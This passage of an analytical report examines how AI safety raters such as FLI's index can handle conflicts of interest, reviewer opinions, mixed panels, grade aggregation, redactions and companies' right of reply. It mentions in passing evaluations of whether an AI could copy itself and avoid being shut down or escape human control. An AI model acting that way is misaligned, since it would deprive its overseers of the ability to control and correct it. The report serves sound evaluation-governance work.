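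Politics could also stop such a plan. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a similar one, in which a board would have chosen the rating agency for each of certain complex bonds. The final law told the financial regulator to study the idea first, and the regulator never put it into effect. The Federation of American Scientists also worries that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. A government pool could then replace pressure from companies with pressure from whoever is in power.

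Anthropic has promised a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support evaluators, including how to fund them. The most useful detail will be who picks the evaluator. Bak-Coleman argues that the existing independence standard can't stop evaluators from worrying about whether a company will let them back in. A pool wouldn't remove that worry if the company still chose whom to invite. Random assignment would remove it, because evaluators couldn't earn another invitation by writing a favorable report.

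### What an index could copy

Companies neither choose nor pay the reviewers for FLI's index, so it already has the two features that people usually praise in the Gujarat experiment. But it lacks the experiment's second measurement. FLI could randomly select 11 of the 54 domain grades (nine companies across six domains), about a fifth, and have a second panel grade the same evidence without seeing the first panel's results. The first panel wouldn't know in advance which grades would be repeated, so it would have a reason to be careful with all of them.

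Somebody other than FLI would have to choose the second panel, because a panel chosen by FLI would probably share the first one's outlook. Even then, a disagreement over judgment would be harder to settle than one in Gujarat, where technicians could take measurements with an instrument.

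## What does disclosing funders and opinions achieve?

FLI would need money and time for a second panel, but it could publish its reviewers' financial ties and opinions almost for free. Many AI evaluators already disclose some of their conflicts of interest. But their rules cover money much better than opinions, and experiments suggest that readers often don't know how to use a disclosure.

### What AI evaluators disclose

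METR says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses any that remain in its reports on companies. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, it also admitted what pressure from its relations with companies had changed, which is more useful to readers than a list of donors.

SecureBio, which helped write the AEF-1 standard, has published an account of how it follows it. It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, takes no money for other assessments, and reports which applies each time. It never accepts funding that depends on the results, lets no AI developer control its work, and discloses other relevant conflicts. However, Bak-Coleman found that an evaluator can fill in the AEF-1 checklist correctly without mentioning that a team member is discussing a job with the company being assessed.

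Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes a more commercial approach. Apollo, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, generally charges clients a market rate. It refuses other grants or investments from organizations it evaluates, and it removes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company. Its conflict rules cover money but not opinions, although the same post states Apollo's goal of reducing or preventing the development of AI that could be catastrophic.

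Individuals sometimes disclose more than any policy requires. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, wrote that she had sold all her OpenAI equity to minimize real or perceived conflicts with METR's work. She also disclosed that she had signed an agreement with a non-disparagement clause when she left OpenAI, though lawyers had since told her it was probably unenforceable. A promise not to criticize a former employer could affect a grade more than owning a few shares would, but a financial disclosure form would not cover it.

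Brundage and colleagues, who proposed public registers and waiting periods, note that many experts hold equity in AI companies, so a strict ban on shareholders would exclude them. The proposal's listed contributors include Robert Trager, who joined FLI's panel this year, and Yoshua Bengio, who was on the first panel. Contributors don't necessarily agree with every recommendation.

Governments have started to take an interest too. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that a California law enacted in September 2026 will require AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. ISED, Canada's federal department for innovation and science, includes potential conflicts of interest in a short list of the minimum that evaluators should report (*What information should AI evaluators share?*).

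*Audit Cards* (2025) reviewed existing evaluation reports and found that most omitted the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the access they had. It proposes a standard summary of who carried out an evaluation and under what conditions.

### FLI asks companies for more than it publishes

In its company survey, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asks six questions about outside safety testing, including the testers' financial, governance and commercial ties. The only information it publishes about its own reviewers' ties is short biographies and a general assurance.

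The biographies give some useful information. Revanur's says that Encode advocates for regulation, and Krueger's says that he founded Evitable, though not that Evitable campaigns on AI risk. But a biography is a list of achievements. If it doesn't mention shares in an AI company, the reviewer may own none, or FLI may never have asked. A declaration form would settle this by requiring reviewers who own no shares to write "none".

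A company usually chooses its outside testers and often pays them, while no graded company chooses or pays FLI's reviewers. FLI could use this to defend the difference in disclosure, and it is a good reason to question companies' testers more closely. But it doesn't justify publishing nothing about the reviewers, whose known ties include grants from FLI and a fee from a graded company's owner. Seven reviewers' answers to the same three questions would fit on one page of a report that is over 100 pages long.

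On its finance page, the Future of Life Institute describes its conflict-of-interest policy as binding its directors, and none of the reviewers is one.

### Why opinions are harder to handle than money

Kalkar and colleagues think disclosure and recusal (stepping aside from a decision) can manage financial conflicts at independent verification organizations, licensed bodies that would check whether AI systems meet set requirements. Under their proposal, for example, nobody could evaluate a company if they or a close relative directly owned its shares. They say that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain, and that both tasks need more research.

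Opinions are hard to identify because they leave no reliable record. A broker's statement can prove whether a reviewer owns 200 shares, but a reviewer's opinion of OpenAI may be vague or may have changed since last year, and even the reviewer may not fully know it.

Recusal is a poor way to limit the influence of reviewers' opinions, because whoever replaces a reviewer with strong views will have views too. The effect of an opinion is also harder to predict than that of a shareholding. A reviewer who fears AI might give Anthropic a lower score for building powerful systems or a higher one for taking the danger seriously.

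As a partial remedy, Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to state their value judgments openly and keep a record connecting each finding to its evidence. They also think verification organizations shouldn't decide for themselves which risks deserve regulation, partly because they worry about ideological capture. FLI does something similar when it chooses its own domains, though it is a private publisher and not a licensed verifier.

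In their own paper, they argue that AI evaluation should pay more attention to everyday harms and focus less exclusively on catastrophes, and they recommend a testing initiative called FRAME. A footnote discloses that two of them organize FRAME. The disclosure gives readers a good reason to read the recommendation carefully, but it doesn't mean the recommendation is wrong.

Some researchers think opinions don't belong on conflict-of-interest forms. In a 2016 article, *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, Lisa Bero and Quinn Grundy argued that including beliefs and personal experience muddles the concept, distracts from financial conflicts, and could exclude people for who they are. They are probably right that opinions shouldn't be called conflicts of interest, but a reader of a safety index can still benefit from knowing what a reviewer thought beforehand,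 as long as nobody treats holding an opinion as misconduct.

### How readers react to disclosed funding

The best-known experiment on disclosed funding is *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, which Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues published in 2012. They sent 503 American internists summaries of invented trials of three invented drugs, and 269 responded. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary named a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), or nobody as the funder.

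The physicians could tell good trials from bad ones, but they also judged trials less favorably when industry funded them. Compared with naming no funder, industry funding reduced the odds of a higher rigor rating by 37% and the odds of greater willingness to prescribe the drug by 32%. Compared with NIH funding, it reduced the odds of greater willingness to prescribe by almost half (an odds ratio of 0.52). If half of physicians would prescribe a drug after an NIH trial, this ratio implies that about a third would do so after an identical industry trial.

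The discount was about the same however rigorous the trial was. Some discount makes sense even for a rigorous trial, because the usual quality checks miss part of the bias in sponsored research. But with a flat discount, a company gains little trust by running a better trial. If readers treated FLI's reviewers the same way, a careful reviewer who declared a grant would lose as much credibility as a careless one.

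Later experiments found much weaker reactions. In 2014, Céline Buffel du Vaure and colleagues showed trial abstracts to 354 French general practitioners. Some abstracts disclosed only the funding source, some disclosed both the funding source and the authors' conflicts of interest, and some disclosed neither. The researchers found no sign of a large effect on the doctors' confidence in the conclusions.

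In 2019, Leslie John and colleagues reported a larger test, on real decisions, in the *BMJ*. *Annals of Emergency Medicine* gave the authors' conflict-of-interest disclosures to a randomly chosen group of its peer reviewers and withheld them from the rest. Across 1,480 manuscripts and about 3,000 reviews, the disclosures did not significantly affect the reviewers' scores.

The peer-review result is probably more relevant to a long report like FLI's, because the peer reviewers had a whole paper to consider, while Kesselheim's physicians read a short summary that named the funder. Most people learn about FLI's grades from news stories, and a declaration in the report won't affect them unless a journalist mentions it.

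### Does campaigning cost a scientist credibility?

Disclosing a campaign could also be harmless if readers don't mind scientists campaigning. John Kotcher and colleagues tested this in their 2017 paper *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* They showed 1,235 Americans a biography of an invented climate scientist and one of six versions of a social media post by him. The versions ranged from reporting a finding to urging action in general to recommending a particular policy.

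His credibility was similarly high in five of the six versions, including one in which he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. It dropped only when he recommended building more nuclear plants. Readers seem to have reacted to that policy more than to advocacy itself, either because they objected to it or perhaps because they didn't expect it from a climate scientist. But only about 200 people saw each version, so the study could easily have missed a small drop in credibility.

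The same year, Lindsey Beall and colleagues ran a follow-up with 2,453 Americans, covering flu, marijuana, climate change and severe weather. Advocating a solution raised the scientist's credibility in some cases and lowered it in one. The result depended largely on whether readers thought the scientist wanted to serve the public or to persuade it.

FLI is more like a scientific journal, which also judges other people's work. *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden in the 2020 American election, and Floyd Jiuyun Zhang later tested the effect in an experiment with 4,260 people, published in 2023. Trump supporters who learned about the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less and were less likely to request its articles on COVID-19 vaccines, while Biden supporters' trust hardly changed.

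If the same thing happens with AI, FLI's November condemnation of Anthropic will have hurt its credibility little among people who want a ban on superintelligence, but considerably among people who admire Anthropic. However, none of these experiments involved someone grading companies. People may be happy for a climate scientist to recommend a policy but less happy for a rater to campaign against a company it grades.

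### When disclosure makes advice worse

The studies so far treat the adviser's behaviour as fixed. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, 2005) let it vary. The 147 participants acted as either estimators or advisers. Estimators guessed how much money was in jars of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers could examine the jars more closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30, and they each gave an estimator a suggestion.

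The researchers always paid estimators for accuracy. They paid some advisers for the estimator's accuracy too, and paid others more if the estimator guessed high. They told some estimators about the second arrangement but not others. The average results were these:

| How the researchers paid the adviser | Adviser's suggestion | Estimator's guess | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | $16.48 | $14.21 | $2.27 |
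| For high guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $3.35 |
| For high guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.02 |

Disclosure made the estimators more sceptical, and they discounted the advice by $2.67 more. But the advisers raised their suggestions by $4.00, so the estimators guessed $1.33 higher than they would have without disclosure.

Cain and his colleagues suggested two reasons for the exaggeration. Advisers who expect listeners to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate. They may also feel that giving biased advice is no longer wrong once the listener has been warned.

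FLI reviewers don't earn more by giving high or low grades, so the result may not fully apply to them. The first reason could still apply to opinions if reviewers thought readers would dismiss their low grades as pessimism. The second could also apply, since a reviewer who has declared that no company should be building superintelligence might feel freer to base grades on that conviction because readers already know about it.

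Disclosure can also improve behaviour before anyone reads it. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Advisers who knew their choice would be disclosed were more likely to avoid the conflict and gave less biased advice. In Cain's experiment, the advisers couldn't avoid the conflict.

The best argument for making FLI's reviewers declare their ties is that disclosure can help prevent conflicts of interest. A reviewer can turn down consulting work from a graded company, and FLI can choose somebody else if a candidate's form shows a serious conflict. The argument is weaker for opinions because people can't easily avoid having them, though reviewers can decide not to sign a petition while they're on the panel.

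### A specimen declaration

The form below is for an invented reviewer, Carla Weiss, a computer scientist who grades two invented companies, Alder and Birch, with six colleagues. She signs it before she sees the evidence, because a reviewer who writes down their views after grading could adjust them to fit the grades. It covers four years, the period *PNAS* asks authors about.

| Subject | Declaration |
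|---|---|
| Equity | No shares or options in any graded company. Sold all Alder shares in 2024. Pension of $300,000 in a general fund, which has about 2% of its money in Birch. |
| Grants and fees | $80,000 for my university lab in 2025 from a foundation whose founder owns Alder shares. $4,000 from Birch in 2024 for a talk, including travel. Nothing from the index's publisher. |
| Employment | Safety researcher at Alder until 2023. Turned down a job offer from Birch in January 2026. |
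| Legal restrictions | Signed a non-disparagement agreement with Alder in 2023. Alder released me from it in 2024. |
| Family | My brother works in sales at Birch. |
| Campaigns | Signed the publisher's petition for a ban on superintelligence. Testified for a state safety bill that Birch opposed. |
| Views on AI risk | I think there is about a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad this century. I doubt that any current method could control a superhuman system, so I don't expect to give any company more than a C for Existential Safety. |

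University rules are a good source for the financial rows. MIT (2025) counts pay, sponsored travel and equity toward a researcher's total from one organization, and tells researchers, "When in doubt-disclose." Adding up the ties to each company keeps a reviewer from dismissing several modest payments one at a time.

A reader could reasonably ignore Weiss's pension. She has about $6,000 in Birch, so if a bad grade lowered Birch's share price by 1%, she would lose $60. The reader could also see that she has no financial reason to please the publisher, though she agrees with it about superintelligence. If the index gave credit for signing the publisher's petition, she would probably think the credit was deserved.

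Her last sentence is the most useful one on the form. From it, readers learn that her grades for Existential Safety will probably be low for every company, which they couldn't infer from a probability of 10% alone. Besides being severe, capping grades at a C hides real differences between companies. If Alder deserves a B and Birch a C, both get a C. Before grading starts, the publisher could ask her what evidence would change her mind, or give that domain to someone else.

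A reader could not tell whether she favours Alder or Birch, and adding up her ties to each would only produce a guess. She used to work at Alder, and a foundation linked to one of its shareholders funds her lab, but people sometimes leave a company because they dislike how it behaves. Her brother works at Birch, which once offered her a job, but she turned the job down and testified for a bill that Birch opposed.

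A reader also couldn't correct the published score. Suppose you decided that Weiss had marked Birch a full letter too low in every domain. With seven reviewers grading everything, you would add 1/7, or about 0.14 points, to Birch's overall score. But her declaration gives you no reason to choose a full letter over a third of a letter or no correction at all, and you can't check her grades if they are confidential. The physicians in Kesselheim's study had the same problem and seem to have responded by marking down every industry-funded trial by about the same amount.

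The form also depends on Weiss's honesty. Anyone can look up her testimony and her signature on the petition, but outsiders usually can't see who owns shares in a private company or who has received a job offer. A colleague who lists less on the form isn't necessarily more neutral than she is.

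## What do mixed panels, published reasons and a right of reply achieve?

Readers can learn a reviewer's opinions from a form like Weiss's, but the form doesn't change her grades. FLI could also change how it produces the grades, and critics most often ask it to include some sceptics on the panel.

### Worried and unworried experts working together

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* is the closest thing to a test of a mixed panel. In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. They worked together and barely changed their estimates. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI, recommended the concerned experts. Open Philanthropy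 also paid for the project.

The participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. All participants estimated, at the start and again at the end, the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

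| Group | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned (11 people) | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics (11 people) | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

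Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the failure. The two groups started from different worldviews. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often been fatal for less intelligent ones.

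The two groups also looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

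Scientists who work with a rival on this kind of project report somewhat more change in beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. One participant had learned when each side's intuition held. But those scientists could usually run an experiment together, which isn't possible for a plan to control a system that doesn't exist yet.

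Members of a mixed panel might still agree more about grades than about probabilities. One sceptic in the forecasting project wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing most of humanity should lead to the same policy, because both are far too high. A rater with that view could give a weak safety plan an F, just as Russell or Krueger would.

The two groups would probably agree most on Risk Assessment. Both said that tests for dangerous capabilities would change their minds, and FLI's first indicator in that domain covers such tests. Progress in alignment research, which FLI counts under Existential Safety, mattered mainly to the concerned group. If a panel drawn from both groups gave a company an F for its testing, the company could hardly attribute the grade to the reviewers' alarm about AI.

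### Who gets invited decides the average

When the two sides disagree, averaging their grades creates a new problem. Suppose a panel of seven grades a plan for controlling advanced AI from Alder, an invented company. Every worried reviewer gives the plan a D (1.0) and every unworried reviewer gives it a B (3.0).

| Worried reviewers | Unworried reviewers | Average | Published grade |
|---|---|---|---|
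| 6 | 1 | 1.29 | D |
| 5 | 2 | 1.57 | D+ |
| 4 | 3 | 1.86 | C- |
| 3 | 4 | 2.14 | C |
| 2 | 5 | 2.43 | C+ |
| 1 | 6 | 2.71 | B- |

Alder's plan and each side's opinion of it are the same in every row, so the publisher determines the grade by choosing whom to invite. Using the median instead of the mean would make this worse, since the grade would jump from a D to a B when a single seat went to the other side.

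Nobody can say what the correct split of opinions on a mixed panel is. The split would differ depending on whether the panel matched the opinions of AI researchers, superforecasters or voters. Choosing an even split, though it looks neutral, is also a judgment about AI risk because it treats two camps as equally credible.

FLI could avoid choosing by publishing the spread of grades. In the third row, Alder gets four Ds and three Bs. Birch gets five C- grades and two C+ grades from the same panel, which average 1.87, so both companies get a C-. That is a fair summary of what the reviewers think of Birch, but no reviewer gave Alder a C- or came close to it. A reader who saw all seven grades would learn that experts are split over Alder and could look up the reasons on each side.

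### Adjusting for strict and lenient experts

Statisticians can partly correct for experts who use a scale differently. V-Dem, the democracy dataset whose staff checked their own experts for pessimism, makes this correction every year. *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) explains the method.

About five experts rate each country in each year. For political killings, for example, they choose a number from 0, where the state kills opponents systematically, to 4, where it never kills them. The categories in between are vague, so two experts who know the same facts may choose different numbers.

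The model assumes that each country has a true score, *z*, which nobody can observe directly. An expert perceives *z* plus a random error with a typical size of σ. Each expert also has personal thresholds, τ₁, τ₂ and so on, and picks category *k* when the perceived score is above τₖ₋₁ but no higher than τₖ. The probability of that rating is

Pr(rating = *k*) = F((τₖ − *z*)/σ) − F((τₖ₋₁ − *z*)/σ)

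where F(*x*) is the probability that a random draw from a standard bell curve is less than *x*. A strict expert has high thresholds, and an unreliable expert has a large σ.

Suppose Ines and Tom, the invented reviewers from the start, rate a company whose true score is 0.5, and both have a σ of 1. Ines gives at least a B to anything she perceives as above 0, while Tom requires 1. The chance of at least a B is then 69% from Ines and 31% from Tom. If she gives a B and he gives a C, they may well have perceived the same score. The model estimates every expert's thresholds and errors along with the countries' scores, and gives more weight to the reliable experts.

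It can only do this if experts rate some of the same cases. If Tom rated only Norway and Ines only Chile, a low rating for Norway could mean that Norway is worse or that Tom is stricter. Most V-Dem experts rate one country, so the project recruits some to rate a second.

V-Dem also uses anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented cases. They include no country name or date, so every expert can rate them without special knowledge. Because everyone reads the same text, any systematic difference in the ratings comes from the experts. Staff write each vignette to fall near the boundary between two categories, where ratings reveal most about an expert's thresholds. In 2018 V-Dem replaced about a fifth of the vignettes because experts had ranked them in inconsistent orders.

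#### Why FLI can't simply borrow the model

FLI's scale has 13 grades, from A+ to F, so each reviewer has 12 thresholds. If all seven reviewers graded a domain, the model would need to estimate 100 unknowns from 63 grades: 84 thresholds, seven error sizes and nine company scores. Merging the scale into five letters would cut the unknowns to 44, which is still far too many to estimate with any confidence from 63 grades.

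A model can always produce an answer by adding assumptions, but the answer then depends mostly on those assumptions. Pemstein and colleagues had this problem even with far more data than FLI has. Their experts all agreed that there were no political killings in the Netherlands in 2013 and 2014, yet a conventional version of the model lowered the country's score for those years. Too few experts had rated both the Netherlands and other countries, so the model pulled the Dutch score toward the world average. The team now starts from the experts' plain average and departs from it only where there is enough evidence. With data as sparse as FLI's, this method would mostly produce the plain average.

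FLI's design also makes it less necessary to correct for strictness. Its reviewers grade every company in the domains they take on, so a strict reviewer lowers all nine averages about equally. Suppose Ines averages 2.5 across the nine companies and Tom averages 1.5. Adjusting both averages to 2.0 would lower each of her grades by 0.5 and raise each of his by 0.5, leaving every company's average unchanged.

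Vignettes would be more useful to FLI than the model. FLI could add two invented companies to each domain and keep them unchanged between editions. If the panel gave one of them a C in December and a D+ in July, the panel's standards would have risen, because the invented company can't have changed. FLI could then tell whether the recent fall in Risk Assessment grades came from the companies or the reviewers. A separate panel of sceptics could grade the same two cases in an afternoon, which would show how severe FLI's panel is relative to theirs. Neither test would show which panel was right, and returning reviewers might remember their old grades.

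V-Dem publishes a range of uncertainty with each score, and FLI could do the same without a statistical model. FLI publishes Z.ai's 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud's 0.87 with no range, which encourages readers to treat a difference of 0.01 as meaningful.

### What FLI withholds, and whom that protects

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) publishes its evidence and the companies' survey answers in full. It publishes much less about how reviewers turned the evidence into grades, because written justifications are optional and FLI quotes only some of them. A reader can find out what OpenAI told FLI about whistleblowing, but not why OpenAI's Governance and Accountability grade was a C rather than a B-.

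SaferAI's staff published their reasoning for all 780 of their scores, so it can be done. But they score companies as their job, while FLI's reviewers are busy professors, so FLI could reasonably ask them for one sentence per grade. A reviewer who graded all six domains would write 54 sentences, or about three pages.

The harder decision is whether to publish individual grades. FLI has several options between complete secrecy and signed grades:

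| What FLI could publish | What readers could check | Risk of exposing a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Averages only, as now | Nothing about disagreement | Low |
| The grades for each company and domain, sorted from high to low | How divided the panel was | Low |
| Each reviewer's grades under a number | Severity, favouritism and the effect of leaving one reviewer out | Moderate to high |
| Signed grades | All of the above, and whether a reviewer's ties match the grades | Certain |

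The Forecasting Research Institute published anonymized data and the code needed to repeat its analysis of the 22 people who disagreed about AI risk, but it didn't have to publish those people's names and biographies. FLI names its seven reviewers and assigns domains by expertise, so a company could probably match some of the numbered reviewers to names. For example, if only one reviewer skipped all the technical domains, that person would be easy to identify.

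Reviewers have good reasons to want protection. OpenAI has subpoenaed one reviewer's organization, although not over her grades. Academics may also depend on AI companies for access to models, research money and jobs for their students.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers are more likely to decline when they can't remain anonymous. In a randomized trial published in the *BMJ* in 1999, Susan van Rooyen and colleagues asked some of the journal's peer reviewers to let authors see their names. The quality of the reviews hardly changed, but 35% of those asked to sign declined to review, compared with 23% of the others. Refusals would probably be more common if the reviewers were assessing a company with a large legal department.

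Confidentiality hides a reviewer's grades from the companies and the public but not from FLI, which collects them. A reviewer whose organization receives FLI grants might want to give Anthropic an A- while FLI's leaders are condemning the company. Confidentiality would not protect that reviewer from FLI, the one party that could withdraw funding in response. Having an outside statistician collect the grades and pass on only the sorted lists would fix this cheaply.

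The sorted lists seem the best choice for the main report. They would show whether a C reflects agreement among reviewers or averages out high and low grades, and they would expose reviewers barely more than the averages do. They can't show favouritism, because a reader couldn't follow one reviewer from company to company. To check for favouritism, FLI could give the full grades to an outside researcher who agreed to keep them private and publish only the results.

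### Anthropic's redactions

METR's November 5, 2026, report on Anthropic illustrates what readers lose when they can't check the reasons for a judgment. METR was trying to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining computing power, staffing figures, employee surveys and performance data on released and unreleased models, and interviewing about 15 employees.

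The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models. A speedup of 1.1 times would be almost too small to notice, while at 2.9 times, a year's progress would take about four months.

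A reader deciding which figure to believe would want to see the evidence that persuaded METR, but Anthropic removed most of it. METR added that much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were still very unsure how to put it together. Outsiders most need to see this kind of evidence, because otherwise they have to adopt the evaluator's judgment along with any bias in it. They have less need to see a document that settles a question, since a trustworthy evaluator can simply report the answer.

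METR's access still gave the public more detail about Anthropic's estimate of how much AI had sped up its research. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said the speedup was considerable but less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw a less certain private version. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

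Anthropic's public sentence was accurate if the figure was 1.97, but most readers would have assumed a lower one. Only an evaluator who had read both versions could have pointed that out.

The difference mattered for a safety decision. METR agreed with Anthropic, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Readers can't weigh that disagreement without the figures behind it.

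Redaction is sometimes less damaging than this. For its *Frontier Risk Report* earlier in the year, METR stated that nothing the four companies had removed was important to its conclusions, apart from what the report noted. In November it couldn't say the same, so it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which at least showed readers what was missing.

Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. As a compromise, it shows this information to evaluators. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), however, that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on judgments that outsiders can't inspect. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI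 system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardized claims that an auditor could mark true or false. People can trust an accountant's signature without seeing the receipts because other accountants would have applied the same rules, but AI evaluators don't have such rules yet.

Cotra's argument applies to FLI's index too, particularly to Existential Safety, where reviewers have no agreed method either. FLI has a weaker excuse for secrecy than Anthropic does. A list of letter grades wouldn't help anyone build a weapon or train a better model, so withholding it can protect only the reviewers.

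### How Stanford lets companies object

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index has the most developed right of reply of the four raters. It scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, with one point for each item a company has disclosed.

For the first edition, in October 2023, Rishi Bommasani, Kevin Klyman and colleagues scored ten companies. Two researchers worked separately and agreed on 85.2% of the 1,000 scores. They discussed the other 148, then sent each company its provisional results and gave it two weeks to object. Eight did, contesting about nine scores each on average. The team changed only one or two per company, so the objections made little difference to the results. The average final score was 37 out of 100, and the top company had 54.

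For the second edition, in May 2024, the team changed the procedure by asking companies to submit a report on all 100 indicators, and 14 did. The average score rose to 58. Much of the increase came from this change, because the companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. A right of reply usually protects the company being assessed, but here it also informed the public.

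For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues revised the indicators, included some companies that didn't submit a report, and again let companies contest their scores. The scorers agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and disagreed on about 138. Two people awarding points at random, at the same overall rate as the team, would have agreed about 52% of the time, so the agreement is good but not close to perfect. The average score fell to about 41. Companies probably became less open, but the comparison with 2024 is rough because the indicators changed and some companies didn't submit reports.

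The procedure works well because most objections are about facts. If a company says it has published the size of its training data, it can send the team a link to check. Objections to an FLI grade would often be about judgment, and a link would not settle whether a company's safety strategy deserves a C+ or a D+.

#### Do replies favour big companies?

A company with 20 policy staff can check every line of its assessment and write a persuasive response to each, while a small startup may not have time to read its own. If a rater corrects only the mistakes that companies report, the remaining errors will mostly be in the assessments of the companies with the fewest staff. This would be a form of favouritism even if the rater treated every objection fairly.

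Stanford's results suggest that a company's size matters less than its willingness to disclose information. In the 2025 edition, the startups Writer and AI21 Labs scored 72 and 66, while Google scored 41 and OpenAI 35. IBM, a large company, came first with 95. The response to FLI's survey also suggests this, since Z.ai answered it and Alibaba Cloud, part of a far bigger company, didn't.

Judging by the first two editions, staff time is probably better spent gathering evidence than raising objections. Objections changed one or two points per company in 2023, while preparing a report in 2024 brought new information on more than 16 indicators. A small company therefore loses little by skipping the objections, but it could lose a lot if nobody has time to gather its evidence. A rater would treat such companies more fairly by helping them with the evidence than by extending the deadline for objections.

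Companies can supply evidence through FLI's survey, but FLI describes no stage at which they can check what its staff have written about them. In 2026, FLI emailed the survey on April 20. It stopped collecting evidence on June 3 and sent the grading sheets to reviewers the same day, which left no time for such a check.

Closing the evidence two weeks earlier would leave enough time for a right of reply. FLI could send each company its own entries and accept perhaps two pages of factual corrections, each supported by a link or document. Companies would write only to FLI's staff, because reviewers shouldn't have to negotiate with the people they grade. During the same two weeks, a second staff member could recheck the entries for companies that didn't reply. FLI could then publish every correction request and its response. If it refused to correct an entry on Mistral, for example, readers could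 check Mistral's evidence and decide who was right.
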